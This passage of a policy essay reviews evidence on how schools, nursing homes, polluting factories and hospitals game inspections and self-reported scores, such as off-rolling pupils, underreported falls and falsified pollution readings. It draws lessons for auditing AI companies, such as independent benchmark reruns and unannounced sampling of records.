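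The studies also compared different things. Hussain relied mainly on pupils' reports about teaching, while the later study dealt mostly with exam results, which past results already predict well. Hussain also reported an average effect of moving up two grades, which would look substantial even if only the outstanding schools really stood out. And if failing an inspection makes a school improve, an accurate fail will poorly predict its later performance. None of these explanations is certain, particularly for parents' satisfaction, which Hussain found to be related to grades but Bokhove and colleagues did not.

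AI systems change much faster than schools. A company may replace a model several times in three years, so a grade for an old model could soon be of little use. A grade for the company's safety practices might remain useful for longer if the people who run them stay.

### Stars for American nursing homes

American nursing homes provide a more direct comparison, because the same rating system includes both inspectors' findings and the homes' own figures. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency responsible for the main public health insurance programmes, gives every home between one and five stars. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) explains how the system worked in the years it covers. CMS started with stars for the annual inspection. Homes also reported their own staffing and quality measures, such as how many residents had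 serious falls. Five stars for either staffing or quality added a star to the overall rating, and one star for either took a star away. A home with three stars from inspectors could therefore get five overall.

Between 2009 and 2013, the share of nursing homes with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40 to 60 per cent. For staffing, it rose from 37.8 to about 53 per cent, according to Huang and Hirth. The spread of inspection stars hardly changed. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* explains that CMS awards these stars by ranking homes against others in the same state. The same proportion gets five stars every year, even if every home improves or every inspector becomes more lenient. The stable spread is therefore not evidence that homes inflated their own figures but could not influence the inspectors.

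Han and colleagues had better evidence from 1,219 nursing homes in California. A home's inspection stars correlated at only about 0.2 with its self-reported stars in the same year, and self-reported improvements were not followed by better inspections the next year. Homes with the same inspection stars also had similar numbers of complaints, whatever they reported about themselves, while homes with the same overall stars had quite different numbers. The extra stars from self-reporting therefore didn't seem to reflect better care. Homes had a motive to inflate them, since average daily profit per resident was $10.44 at a three-star home and $16.88 at a five-star one.

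The complaints are only a partly independent check. Inspection ratings take account of complaint investigations, and the Californian data included some complaints that CMS had already considered, so some link between the two was inevitable. Han and colleagues also estimated how many homes were inflating their ratings. They used homes that showed no sign of inflation to estimate the highest rating a home could plausibly reach, then flagged homes that exceeded it. This identified about 6 per cent of the homes under suspicion. The summary by NIHCM (2017), a foundation that funded the work, gives the figure as "at least 6 percent" of homes. The method finds only extreme cases, so the true figure could be much higher.

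Hospital records suggest that nursing homes underreported serious falls. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, identified 98,669 occasions between 2011 and 2017 when a long-stay nursing home resident went to hospital after a fall that caused a major injury. The rules required homes to report these falls, and they reported 60 per cent of them. The table compares the homes that reported least with those that reported most.

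| | Reported less than half of these falls | Reported at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of falls reported | 33% | 94% |
| Hospital admissions for falls per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published measure of residents with serious falls | 2.63% | 3.71% |
| Stars for self-reported quality | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Stars from inspectors | 2.69 | 2.84 |

Homes that left most of their falls unreported looked safer on the official website, although their residents went to hospital after falls about as often as residents in the other group. These homes had more stars for quality but slightly fewer from inspectors, so inspectors' stars were the better guide here, but only marginally.

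Inspectors' star ratings did not help identify nursing homes that failed to report pressure ulcers. Homes had reported about two thirds of the severe ulcers that sent residents to hospital, and those that reported the fewest had slightly more stars from inspectors than those that reported the most (2.58 against 2.48). States whose homes reported more falls tended to report fewer ulcers. Dishonest homes should have hidden both, so carelessness may explain part of the problem, though the effect on the ratings is the same either way. Homes that left out most falls had twice the share of Black residents as homes that reported nearly all of them, while ulcers showed a weak pattern in the opposite direction. A published score can therefore be biased too, even when it doesn't include an inspector's opinion.

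The problem has continued. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) found 42,864 serious falls in hospital claims for the year to June 2023 (HHS OIG, 2026). Nursing homes had failed to report 43 per cent of them (HHS OIG, 2025). Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report a fall. CMS agreed to HHS OIG's recommendation to make the data more accurate, but HHS OIG still lists it as unimplemented.

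Han and colleagues go too far when they write that homes cannot inflate inspection ratings. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used daily payroll records from nearly every American nursing home to study how homes changed their staffing around inspections. On the busiest day, nurses worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual and nursing assistants 6.6 more. Homes also admitted 9 per cent fewer new residents and temporarily discharged 4 per cent more, mostly to hospitals, so staff had fewer people to look after. Staffing and admissions returned to normal as soon as the inspectors left. Inspections are officially unannounced. CMS has no reliable record of when each one began, so Chen and Dillender could not tell whether homes had prepared in advance or reacted when the inspectors arrived.

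Nursing homes with better inspection ratings kept more of their patients alive. Simply comparing death rates would be misleading, because sicker patients may end up in worse homes. Chen and Dillender therefore compared patients who lived closer to a home with an above-average inspection rating with patients who lived closer to one with a below-average rating. The two groups were equally ill, judging by their ages and medical histories, but those near a highly rated home were more likely to go there. In 5.6 million cases, a stay in a highly rated home reduced the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 15 per cent.

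Both results can hold because the inspection compared homes with each other. If every home adds the same number of staff for a week, all of them look better than they are, but the best still rank highest. But homes with low ratings and those run for profit added more staff than others, and inspection ratings predicted survival better among homes that added less. A regulator that only wants to rank AI companies could therefore tolerate some temporary improvements made for an inspection. They would be a more serious problem for a regulator that has to decide whether a system is safe enough to release, since they might allow every company to pass.

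The inspectors' findings did not always lead to better care. Chen and Dillender looked at 14 kinds of fault that inspectors can record. Homes improved after inspectors recorded some of these faults, but not much after they recorded those with vaguer criteria and smaller fines. Since vague criteria and small fines went together, it isn't clear which explains the difference.

The main difference between these ratings is who collected the evidence. They don't compare holistic judgement with a formula, because CMS turns inspectors' findings into stars by a fixed method and the inspectors work from detailed federal rules. Homes that reported on themselves could leave out a fall without changing their care, but to impress an inspector they had to bring in real nurses, if only for a few days. An AI company that runs a benchmark on its own model and publishes the result is in the same position as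 a home that reports on itself. An outside body could remove much of the company's freedom to report selectively by running the same benchmark itself, without using holistic judgement.

Researchers found the missing falls in hospitals' bills to Medicare, not through inspections or the homes' own figures. Hospitals had no reason to protect a nursing home's rating. AI regulators could look for similar records kept by people with no stake in the score, such as insurers' claims files or customers' logs of what went wrong.

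## Field trials of how inspections are arranged

Regulators can try to give inspectors the same independence that made hospitals' bills a useful check on nursing homes. A few regulators have let researchers test this and other arrangements in randomised trials. The trials vary who pays the inspector, who chooses the places to visit, or how much notice those places get. None compares judgement with scores, so they provide only indirect evidence on that choice.

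### Who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered highly polluting factories to have an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the state regulator. Auditors need relevant degrees and may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off any who file false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

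The trial covered 473 factories in two regions during 2009 and 2010. For 240 of them nothing changed. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They chose each factory's auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days later.
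- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table shows how many readings of airborne particles fell just below the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it).

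| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories were over the limit for particles, while the colleges reported 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed that a factory was within the limit. The reform cut these false readings by about 80 per cent.

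Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms. Factories could also have run their filters specially for auditors, who made appointments, unlike the colleges. That could explain part of the original gap, but not why so many readings fell just below the limit or why audits cost less than the measurements they required.

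About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system were also polluting less than the other factories, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have led factories to change their behaviour only where serious punishment was likely. Part of the average reduction also reflects a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

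The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they couldn't measure what each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign its timing at random. Some parts probably depend on others, since an auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money without reporting more accurately. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, though they warn that the people repeating the readings might eventually start colluding with auditors.

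These auditors reported measurements, which the regulator compared with a fixed limit, so the old system was close to metric scoring. It failed because the auditors depended on the factories for work. Holistic judgement would probably have been at least as vulnerable, since a lenient opinion is harder to disprove than a false reading. Random assignment and central payment could protect either method.

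Repeat visits are harder to apply to judgement. Honest inspectors who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but they may disagree about whether a company takes safety seriously. Paying them for agreement would give them a reason to report whatever they expected a colleague to say. Even the bonus in Gujarat could be gamed by understating one pollutant and overstating another, because the formula averaged an auditor's errors across pollutants.

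An overseer could check much of an AI audit the way chimney readings are checked, by rerunning a random fifth of the auditor's benchmark tests and comparing the scores. It would have to check the auditor's broader conclusions differently, for example by asking for the transcripts and documents behind them.

### Who chooses the target

During the auditor trial, the same economists ran another with the regulator's own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The researchers doubled the rate of inspection for half of 960 factories. Before the trial, inspectors had visited these factories about 1.2 times a year on average. The researchers required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, so officials could not direct them to factories they suspected.

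Doubling the number of inspections increased compliance only slightly. This doesn't seem to be because officials treated the extra cases more leniently. According to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018), the officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from factories in the trial's treatment group, and they responded similarly to similar findings in both groups. The researchers separately tested a letter reminding factories of their obligations, and it had no clear effect.

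The more likely reason is that many of the extra visits went to the wrong places. Random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections officials chose themselves. But the trial had no group that received extra visits chosen by officials, so it could not directly compare random and chosen visits with the same number of inspectors.

Duflo and colleagues made that comparison with a model in which the regulator has an imperfect signal of how much each factory pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They used the trial to estimate important parts of the model. They found that the regulator visited half the factories less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. In simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

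That figure is less certain than a direct trial result. It depends on assumptions, for instance that officials choose factories to reduce pollution, when some might prefer to avoid trouble with a powerful owner. The evidence that officials knew something useful is firmer, because their own visits found more of the worst polluters.

Duflo and colleagues conclude that the regulator still had poor information on pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The auditor trial suggests one reason for the poor information. Officials could have used audit reports to identify the dirtiest factories, but the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Better measurements would therefore have helped officials use their judgement.

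Of these trials, this one comes closest to supporting expert judgement. However, it tested officials' judgement about which factories to inspect, and did not test whether inspectors should reach an overall verdict on each one. It also compared the officials' choices with chance. A formula that ranked factories by past violations, size and industry would be harder to beat, and the experiments on expert prediction suggest that it might do as well as the officials or better.

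Kang and Silveira find that discretion helps at a later stage, when regulators decide on punishments. They studied water pollution in California and conclude that regulators punished similar violations differently mainly because the polluters faced different costs of complying. If regulators could no longer consider these differences, enforcement would cost more, and the polluters whose violations do the most harm would comply less. This result also comes from a model, and it does not concern how inspectors assess what they find.

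Targeted inspections give factories a reason to look clean even if they aren't, because a factory that looks clean can expect few visits. A comparison of pollution totals can miss this weakness. Random visits waste effort on harmless factories, but a factory can't avoid them by looking harmless. A regulator could send most of its inspectors where it suspects a problem and choose a small share of visits at random. If the random visits regularly turned up serious offenders, the regulator would know that its targeting was missing some of them.

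An AI regulator could probably inspect every leading developer, since there are so few. It would be harder to choose which models, records and uses to examine inside each company. The Gujarat results suggest letting examiners follow their suspicions when making this choice, provided they also check a random sample.

### Whether notice matters

Hospitals in many countries need accreditation, which requires visiting surveyors to confirm that the hospital meets a set of standards. Hospitals usually learn the date of a survey six to twelve months ahead, and critics complain that this encourages them to make themselves look better than they normally are. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested whether unannounced surveys would find more faults.

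Of the 30 public hospitals in Denmark, 23 took part. The researchers gave each hospital a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and let all of them believe that the survwould take place in the two days before that meeting. The surveyors arrived as expected at 11 hospitals, chosen at random, and about three months early at the other 12. They worked in pairs, a nurse and a doctor, and rated departments on 113 indicators in areas such as patient identification, prescribing and safe surgery.

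Announcing the survey in advance made almost no difference to the results. Hospitals fell short on 4.0 per cent of ratings in unannounced surveys and 3.5 per cent in announced ones. The researchers estimated the difference at 0.6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.5 points more failures in unannounced surveys to 1.3 points fewer. They also found no clear difference on the standards most critical to patients' safety.

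Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise in failures from 5 to 10 per cent. The result rules out an effect that large, but not a smaller one that could still matter. For example, the interval allows a true rise from 3.5 to 6 per cent, in which case surprise inspections would expose about 70 per cent more failures.

The result is this imprecise because there were so few hospitals. The surveyors made 16,202 ratings, but ratings from the same hospital tend to resemble each other. If each hospital supplies m ratings, and the correlation between them is ρ, the whole collection contains about as much information as

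total ratings / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ratings. The researchers had assumed a correlation of 0.01. With an average of 704 ratings per hospital, that would have made the collection worth about 2,000 independent ratings. The correlation turned out to be 0.11, so it was worth only about 200.

A more basic problem is that the researchers had agreed not to publish individual results or let them affect accreditation, so hospitals that knew the date had little reason to prepare. There were rumours that some had deliberately done nothing, although Ehlers and colleagues could not confirm this. Even in normal years, a poor survey carries no formal financial penalty in Denmark. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much notice helps an organisation that has a lot to lose.

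The measures also gave surprise surveys little chance of finding problems that announced ones would miss. Many of the indicators measured whether a hospital consistently followed an established routine, which it would be unlikely to start in the weeks before a survey or drop straight afterwards. The hospitals already met about 96 per cent of the requirements, and all of them fully met two of the eight most critical standards. By contrast, Ehlers and colleagues cite a pilot study of two Australian accreditation programmes, which indicated that more organisations would fail if surveys came at short notice.

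All the Danish surveyors used a special tool and attended a two-day seminar so that they would examine every hospital the same way. The trial therefore tested unannounced visits only in fairly standardised inspections. Surprise might be more useful to inspectors who are free to pursue anything odd, but the trial did not test this. The surveyors found unannounced visits no more inconvenient than announced ones, so using them would have few drawbacks for a regulator.

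Advance notice probably matters most for things an organisation can change quickly. An AI company could tidy its documents or rehearse its staff in a day, but would need much longer to retrain a model, and it could not produce a year of missing incident records without fabricating them. An inspector who concentrated on slow-changing evidence could give some warning without losing much.

### Deaths during unannounced visits

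American hospitals have much more at stake. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, surveys them unannounced every 18 to 36 months, and a bad result can damage a hospital's reputation or even lead to its closure, according to *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined whether patients fared better while the surveyors were there by comparing patients admitted during a survey with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after.

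The study covered 1.7 million patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03 per cent of those admitted in survey weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks, or about one fewer death for every 550 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93 per cent in survey weeks and 6.41 per cent in other weeks. After adjustment, that difference was 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74.

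The timing of the visits makes this study a fairly good substitute for a randomised trial. Hospitals did not know which week the surveyors would come, so they could not easily have arranged to admit healthier patients. Barnett and colleagues also found no significant change in the number of admissions or the length of patients' stays.

It is unclear what the staff did differently. The numbers of preventable pressure ulcers and nonfatal cardiac arrests did not change, though complications after surgery fell slightly, according to Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). Jena, one of the researchers, had thought that the distraction of a survey might harm patients. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers suggest that staff may concentrate harder when someone is watching. If they are right, this saved lives without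 improving most of the standard safety indicators. But the interval for teaching hospitals comes close to zero, so chance may have exaggerated the effect there.

An unannounced inspection can keep people from preparing, but they can still react once inspectors arrive. This may also help to explain the Danish result. Staff in both groups could see the surveyors on their wards, and if they all became equally careful, comparing the groups would not reveal the change. The American study does not show how much surprise itself contributes, because it includes no announced surveys.

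The extra care was real, unlike gaming by reporting a false pollution reading, and patients admitted that week benefited. But a verdict based on what surveyors saw would have overrated the hospital's care during the rest of the year, much as extra nurses made American nursing homes look better than they were. It would make little difference whether the surveyors formed an overall impression or counted faults on a checklist, since either way they would be assessing an unusually careful week.

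Inspectors can reduce this problem by examining evidence from before they arrived. At an AI company, they could read a random sample of records of how a model behaved with ordinary customers, as long as the company could not choose or alter the records. They could also send the model new test questions through the channel customers use, so that neither staff nor the model would have an obvious sign that an inspection had begun.

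## How schools game inspectors, and how they game scores

Some schools try to deceive inspectors, though staff who take extra care during a visit aren't necessarily doing so. English schools are a good case for comparing the gaming of inspections with the gaming of scores, because they face both Ofsted visits and league tables of exam results. The two overlap, since inspectors also look at results.

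### Three ways to raise a score

Pupils in England take GCSEs at 16, and secondary school league tables are based mainly on the results. Off-rolling means taking a pupil off the school's register for the school's benefit, often so that the pupil's poor GCSE results won't count against the school. Suppose 108 of the 180 pupils in a year group are on course to pass, a rate of 60 per cent. If the school off-rolls 13 of the others early enough that they aren't counted, 108 out of 167 pass and the rate rises to 65 per cent without any pupil having learned more.

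A school could realistically lose 13 pupils in the year before GCSEs. Ofsted uses a statistical model to find schools that lose unusually many pupils in that year, given the pupils' earlier results, poverty and special needs. Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2018) reports that the model picked out 300 of the 2,900 schools that had lost any pupils. More than 19,000 pupils had left, about 4 per cent of the year group, according to Schools Week's *Half of pupils who leave before their GCSEs*. A year later, Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2019) reported 340 such schools. They made up 11 per cent of secondary schools but accounted for 22 per cent of leavers, losing 13 pupils each on average.

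Many of these pupils probably left for ordinary reasons, such as a family move or a place at a specialist school. Staufenberg reports in *Pupils moved in GCSE year from maintained schools as much as MATs* that some schools lost a tenth of their pupils before GCSEs and that headteachers blamed transient populations. But about half of all leavers did not reappear in another state-funded school, and 60 per cent of the schools on Ofsted's first list were also on the second. The model can also miss off-rolling, because it flags only schools that lose at least five pupils and 5 per cent of the total.

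Teachers' accounts suggest that off-rolling is not rare. YouGov's *Exploring the issue of off-rolling* (2019) surveyed 1,018 teachers for Ofsted and found that 24 per cent knew of it happening at a school where they worked or had worked. Among these teachers, 68 per cent said the school had blamed the pupil's behaviour. When asked for their own view, 41 per cent thought league tables were a reason and 20 per cent mentioned the Ofsted grade. The 24 per cent figure is uncertain because only 54 per cent of the teachers surveyed picked the correct definition of off-rolling and no other. Classroom teachers also often had to guess why a pupil had left.

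Schools can also change what pupils study. Ehren, Jones and Perryman, in *Side effects of school inspection; motivations and contexts for strategic responses*, mention redirecting pupils to easier subjects as a way of meeting short-term targets. Progress 8, a league-table measure, shows how this can raise a school's score. It added up a pupil's grades in eight subjects, counting English and mathematics twice, divided the total by ten and compared the result with that of pupils nationally who had done equally well at 11. If a pupil gets grade 4 in everything, and the school replaces one subject with a short vocational course in which almost anyone can get the equivalent of a 7, the pupil's average rises to 4.3. A school that enters its whole year group gains 0.3, as much as if every pupil had improved by a grade in three ordinary subjects.

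Progress 8 compares schools with each other, so if every school games the measure, none gains, and a school that refuses looks worse than before. In *Vocational qualifications, Progress 8 and 'gaming'*, Ing (2018), an Ofsted regional director, acknowledges that some people feel forced into gaming, but adds that most schools do their best for individual pupils.

Where a league table counts passes, a school can instead concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark. In the earlier example, getting nine more of the 180 pupils to pass raises the pass rate as much as losing 13 did, and the easiest nine to help are those who nearly pass already. Ehren and colleagues cite Wiggins and Tymms, who compared primary schools in England, which published league tables, with those in Scotland, which did not. English schools reported focusing more on borderline pupils and teaching a narrower curriculum. But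 pressure does not always favour borderline pupils. Hussain found that the weakest pupils gained most after a school failed an inspection.

Drilling for tests is harder to classify. Tes' *More schools practise 'exam condition' Sats from start of Year 6* (2024) reports a survey in which 57 per cent of outstanding primary schools and 72 per cent of good ones gave pupils practice papers under exam conditions in the autumn, months before the national tests. Pupils who know the format may show more of what they can do, but the practice takes time from other lessons.

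### What schools do for an inspection

The evidence about inspections varies more in quality, and some of the firmest comes from a disciplinary case. Belger, in *Schools can't game inspections, says Ofsted*, reports that a former head of Wapping High School in London admitted backdating a risk assessment. The disciplinary documents say this happened before an Ofsted visit, but the head said the visit was a similar one by the Department for Education. The panel did not ban the head from teaching.

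Official figures also show how many extra staff some academy trusts, which run groups of state schools, bring in for inspections. Cumiskey, in *Revealed*, asked the 20 largest trusts for their numbers over a year, and nine supplied them. Astrea sent 25 people who normally worked elsewhere to a single inspection. GLF sent at least four to every inspection. Ormiston sent seven to one of its nine inspections, five to each of two others and none to four. Astrea said that some of its 25 were providing cover during a strike ballot, and other trusts said that their central staff support schools all year. A former inspector called the practice "akin to gaming", but Ofsted did not think it was a significant issue. The numbers are reliable, but they don't show whether inspectors saw the school as it normally runs. Inspectors could check by asking how often the same people had visited in the previous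 term.

Some schools have also sent difficult pupils away. Holland Park School in London took pupils off site during Ofsted's 2020 visit, according to an investigation the school commissioned. At a school given the pseudonym Northgate, Perryman observed that about 20 of the most troublesome pupils spent inspection week on outdoor courses and day trips. Staff rehearsed the morning meeting that inspectors would attend. When inspectors asked for the work of some low achievers, departments looked for pupils whose books "aren't too low". Perryman's evidence is detailed and first-hand, but it comes from one school, which had eight weeks to prepare under the rules of the time.

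Interviews show that heads try to influence inspectors' opinions as well as what they see. In *A critical friend or the sword of Damocles* (Tian, 2023), eight heads described creating a favourable impression and steering discussions. Six of their schools were rated good, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the tactics helped. Schools also face pressure over scores. Sturrock interviewed 22 teachers for *'Gaming' in the English primary school* and found that they felt pressure to make pupils' assessment data look good.

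Opinion and rumour are weaker evidence. Murphy, who runs a trust, writes in *Heads' sharp practices to game Ofsted only raise the stakes* that schools send disruptive pupils or weaker staff off site. "We all know it happens," Murphy writes, willing to be named but giving no figures. Ehren and colleagues also quote anonymous posts from a teachers' forum. In one, a teacher claims to have stood in for a colleague whom the school had told to stay at home. The teacher says that a deputy head introduced them to the inspectors as acting head of science, and that they then told the inspectors everything. Inspectors can learn from such stories which tricks to look for, but not how often schools use them. When newspapers repeated similar stories in January 2012, Ofsted dismissed them as "anonymous and unsubstantiated". Four days later, its chief inspector announced a plan for inspections without notice.

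Schools usually still get about a day's notice, and some have tried to get more by watching who visits their websites. Ofsted's staff used to look at certain documents on those sites between two and 14 days before an inspection. Whittaker, in *Revealed*, reports that the company Greenhouse School Websites wrote software to recognise this pattern and automatically signed up more than 2,000 client schools for alerts. Several opted out when they learned of this. Schools Week's *Ofsted was aware of gaming school inspection alerts* found that schools had been able to predict visits this way for at least a decade, and that Ofsted knew about it.

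Ofsted changed its procedures in 2024 and says that schools can no longer predict visits from web traffic. Greenhouse disagrees, Chantler-Hicks reports in *Ofsted 'confident' schools can't predict inspections using website downloads*. Greenhouse says that 11 clients that Ofsted telephoned on 5 May 2026 had received their first alert between 13 and 77 days earlier, with an average of 31 days. These figures prove little, because they leave out alerts that were not followed by an inspection. If ordinary visitors set off an alert at each school about once a month, most inspections would come within a few weeks of an alert by chance.

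Practice inspections, or "mocksteds", are open and legal. Teacher Tapp's *Where does the best behaviour happen and the worst* reports that 42 per cent of teachers in schools with one of the two lowest grades had been through one that year. Like practice papers, they may uncover real faults or merely teach people what to say. An AI company could hire former inspectors to run mock inspections with its engineers, and a regulator would struggle to ban this without discouraging honest self-examination.

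### How common heads say it is

Hiding exercise books is deliberate, but a head who cuts drama because inspectors ask mostly about English and mathematics may sincerely believe that good schools do this. Ehren and colleagues, following De Wolf and Janssens, call the first kind of strategic behaviour "intended" and the second "unintended". For *The unintended consequences of school inspection* (2017), Jones, Tymms and colleagues surveyed headteachers in seven countries about both kinds, starting in 2011. The table shows the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement. The researchers had already classified the countries by how much pressure inspection puts on schools.

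| Country and pressure | Heads (about) | Our latest data made the school look better than it is | Inspections have narrowed our curriculum and teaching | Preparation is mainly paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England (high) | 235 | 10% | 40% | 46% |
| Netherlands (high) | 46 | 15% | 51% | 52% |
| Sweden (medium) | 350 | 2% | 9% | 79% |
| Ireland (medium) | 125 | 14% | 12% | 37% |
| Czech Republic (medium) | 43 | 2% | 19% | 84% |
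| Switzerland (low) | 60 | 8% | 5% | 70% |
| Austria (low) | 300 | 7% | 2% | 46% |
| All | 1,150 | 7% | 15% | 58% |

Narrowing was much more common where pressure was high. Misrepresentation showed no clear pattern and was only slightly more common in England than in Austria. Lower stakes might therefore reduce narrowing without reducing misrepresentation much. But the comparison covers only seven countries, and they differ in other ways. England also publishes exam league tables, which could have narrowed teaching even without inspectors.

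The national figures are rough. Only 4 per cent of the Irish primary heads the researchers approached replied, compared with 77 per cent of Austrian secondary heads. The Dutch figure for misrepresentation amounts to seven people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29 per cent.

Heads might also hide their own misconduct. Jones and colleagues checked their honesty by asking teachers in England and the Netherlands whether their head discouraged teaching methods that inspectors might not like. In 80 per cent of cases, the teacher's answer was within one point of the head's on a five-point scale. But about three quarters would have matched this closely by chance if the teachers' answers had the same spread as the heads' and were unrelated to them. The check also did not cover misleading data, which heads had most reason to lie about.

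Older surveys asked a looser question and found much higher figures. Ehren and colleagues cite one from 1999 in which 81 per cent of heads said inspectors had not seen the school in its normal state. In another, from 1996, a third of teachers said the inspector had not seen a typical lesson. But schools had weeks to prepare then, and a lesson can be untypical simply because a stranger is watching.

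### Ritualism

People can do what inspectors ask without deceiving anyone and still fail to achieve its purpose. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, call this ritualism, an idea they take from the sociologist Robert Merton: accepting the official way of reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal itself. One American nursing home, ordered to write goals into residents' care plans, chose goals that were easy to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week". Meanwhile, many residents had been getting their sleeping pills at eight in the morning instead of eight in the evening for three weeks.

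Window dressing stops when the inspectors leave, whereas a nursing home can write meaningless care plans all year round, and its staff may think they are simply doing their jobs. Braithwaite and colleagues saw homes bring in extra staff, flowers and pets when they knew an inspection was coming. In Sydney in 2005, the researchers arrived half an hour early and found staff spraying scent through the building to hide the smell of urine.

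Inspectors can be ritualistic too. Those who visited the home with the badly timed sleeping pills thought it should probably close, but they responded weakly because a lawyer had recently given them a hard time over another case and they didn't want to go through that again.

Braithwaite and colleagues also explain why rules multiply. A nursing home that fails a broad standard complains that a similar home passed. Its trade association asks for a more specific standard, and consumer groups agree because they think vague ones are hard to enforce. Politicians can please both sides by adding a rule. This is easy for them because inspectors rarely get extra time to check it and instead spend a little less time on the older rules. A regulator that begins with holistic judgement could therefore end up with a checklist without deciding to adopt one.

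Ritualism does not seem to need high stakes. In the European survey, Czech and Swedish heads were much more likely than English ones to say that preparing for inspection was mainly paperwork. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is because Czech inspectors mostly check compliance with regulations. The paperwork may still have been useful, since writing down a procedure can help people follow it. An AI company could write a careful risk assessment before every release and never change a release because of one. An inspector could test for this by asking which decisions the assessments had changed.

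### Can a school fool every source?

Ofsted responds to accusations of gaming by saying that its inspectors use many kinds of evidence, from lesson visits to parents' surveys. They also check whether pupils know what the school says it has taught them, and ask which pupils, if any, are missing and why. A spokesperson told Belger that it would be "impossible" for a school to game all of these.

The argument is strong if each source can reveal a problem independently. If there are five sources and each has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the problem, the chance that none does is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. But one trick can affect several sources. Sending 20 disruptive pupils away makes lessons calmer, gives teachers less to complain about and removes some of the pupils whom inspectors most need to meet. If those three sources then reveal nothing, the chance that the other two also reveal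 nothing is 0.4², or 16 per cent. A school also needs to distort only enough sources to change its grade.

Holland Park is the most awkward case for Ofsted. Its inspectors rated the school outstanding in 2020 and wrote that staff respected its leaders. The school's own investigation later supported whistleblowers who had described a "toxic" environment, and claimed that leaders had destroyed staff questionnaires. If so, they interfered with one of Ofsted's sources of evidence. The whistleblowers said they had told Ofsted about the deception straight after the visit. Ofsted said it remained confident in the 2020 inspection, but it downgraded the school to inadequate after the allegations became public.

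Ofsted did better in other cases. At Atam Academy in Essex, someone leaked inspectors a message apparently telling staff they could hide poor exercise books in a cupboard. Ofsted downgraded the school from outstanding to requires improvement. Allen-Kinross reports in *Ormiston school rapped for off-rolling pupils to PRU* that inspectors also found "well established" off-rolling at Ormiston Denes Academy in Suffolk. Ofsted had earlier praised the school for raising standards, which suggests that inspectors can detect gamed results but may need more than one visit.

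Inspectors found much less off-rolling than the statistics might suggest. Between September 2018 and June 2019 they visited about 100 schools with high levels of pupil movement, and only five of the published reports mentioned off-rolling. Perhaps most of the schools had good explanations, or perhaps inspectors could not disprove the explanations they heard.

Teachers' opinions do not settle the matter either. In Ofsted's *Asking teachers what they think* (2022), over 80 per cent of teachers thought their school's latest outcome was fair, including more than half of those in schools with one of the two lowest grades. But teachers at a school with a flattering grade might well call it fair. Tes' *Just third of teachers say Ofsted can accurately inspect in 3 days* (2024) reports that only 35 per cent of teachers thought inspectors could judge a school accurately in three days or fewer, and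 41 per cent thought they couldn't do so in any length of time.

### Which does more harm, and which is easier to find

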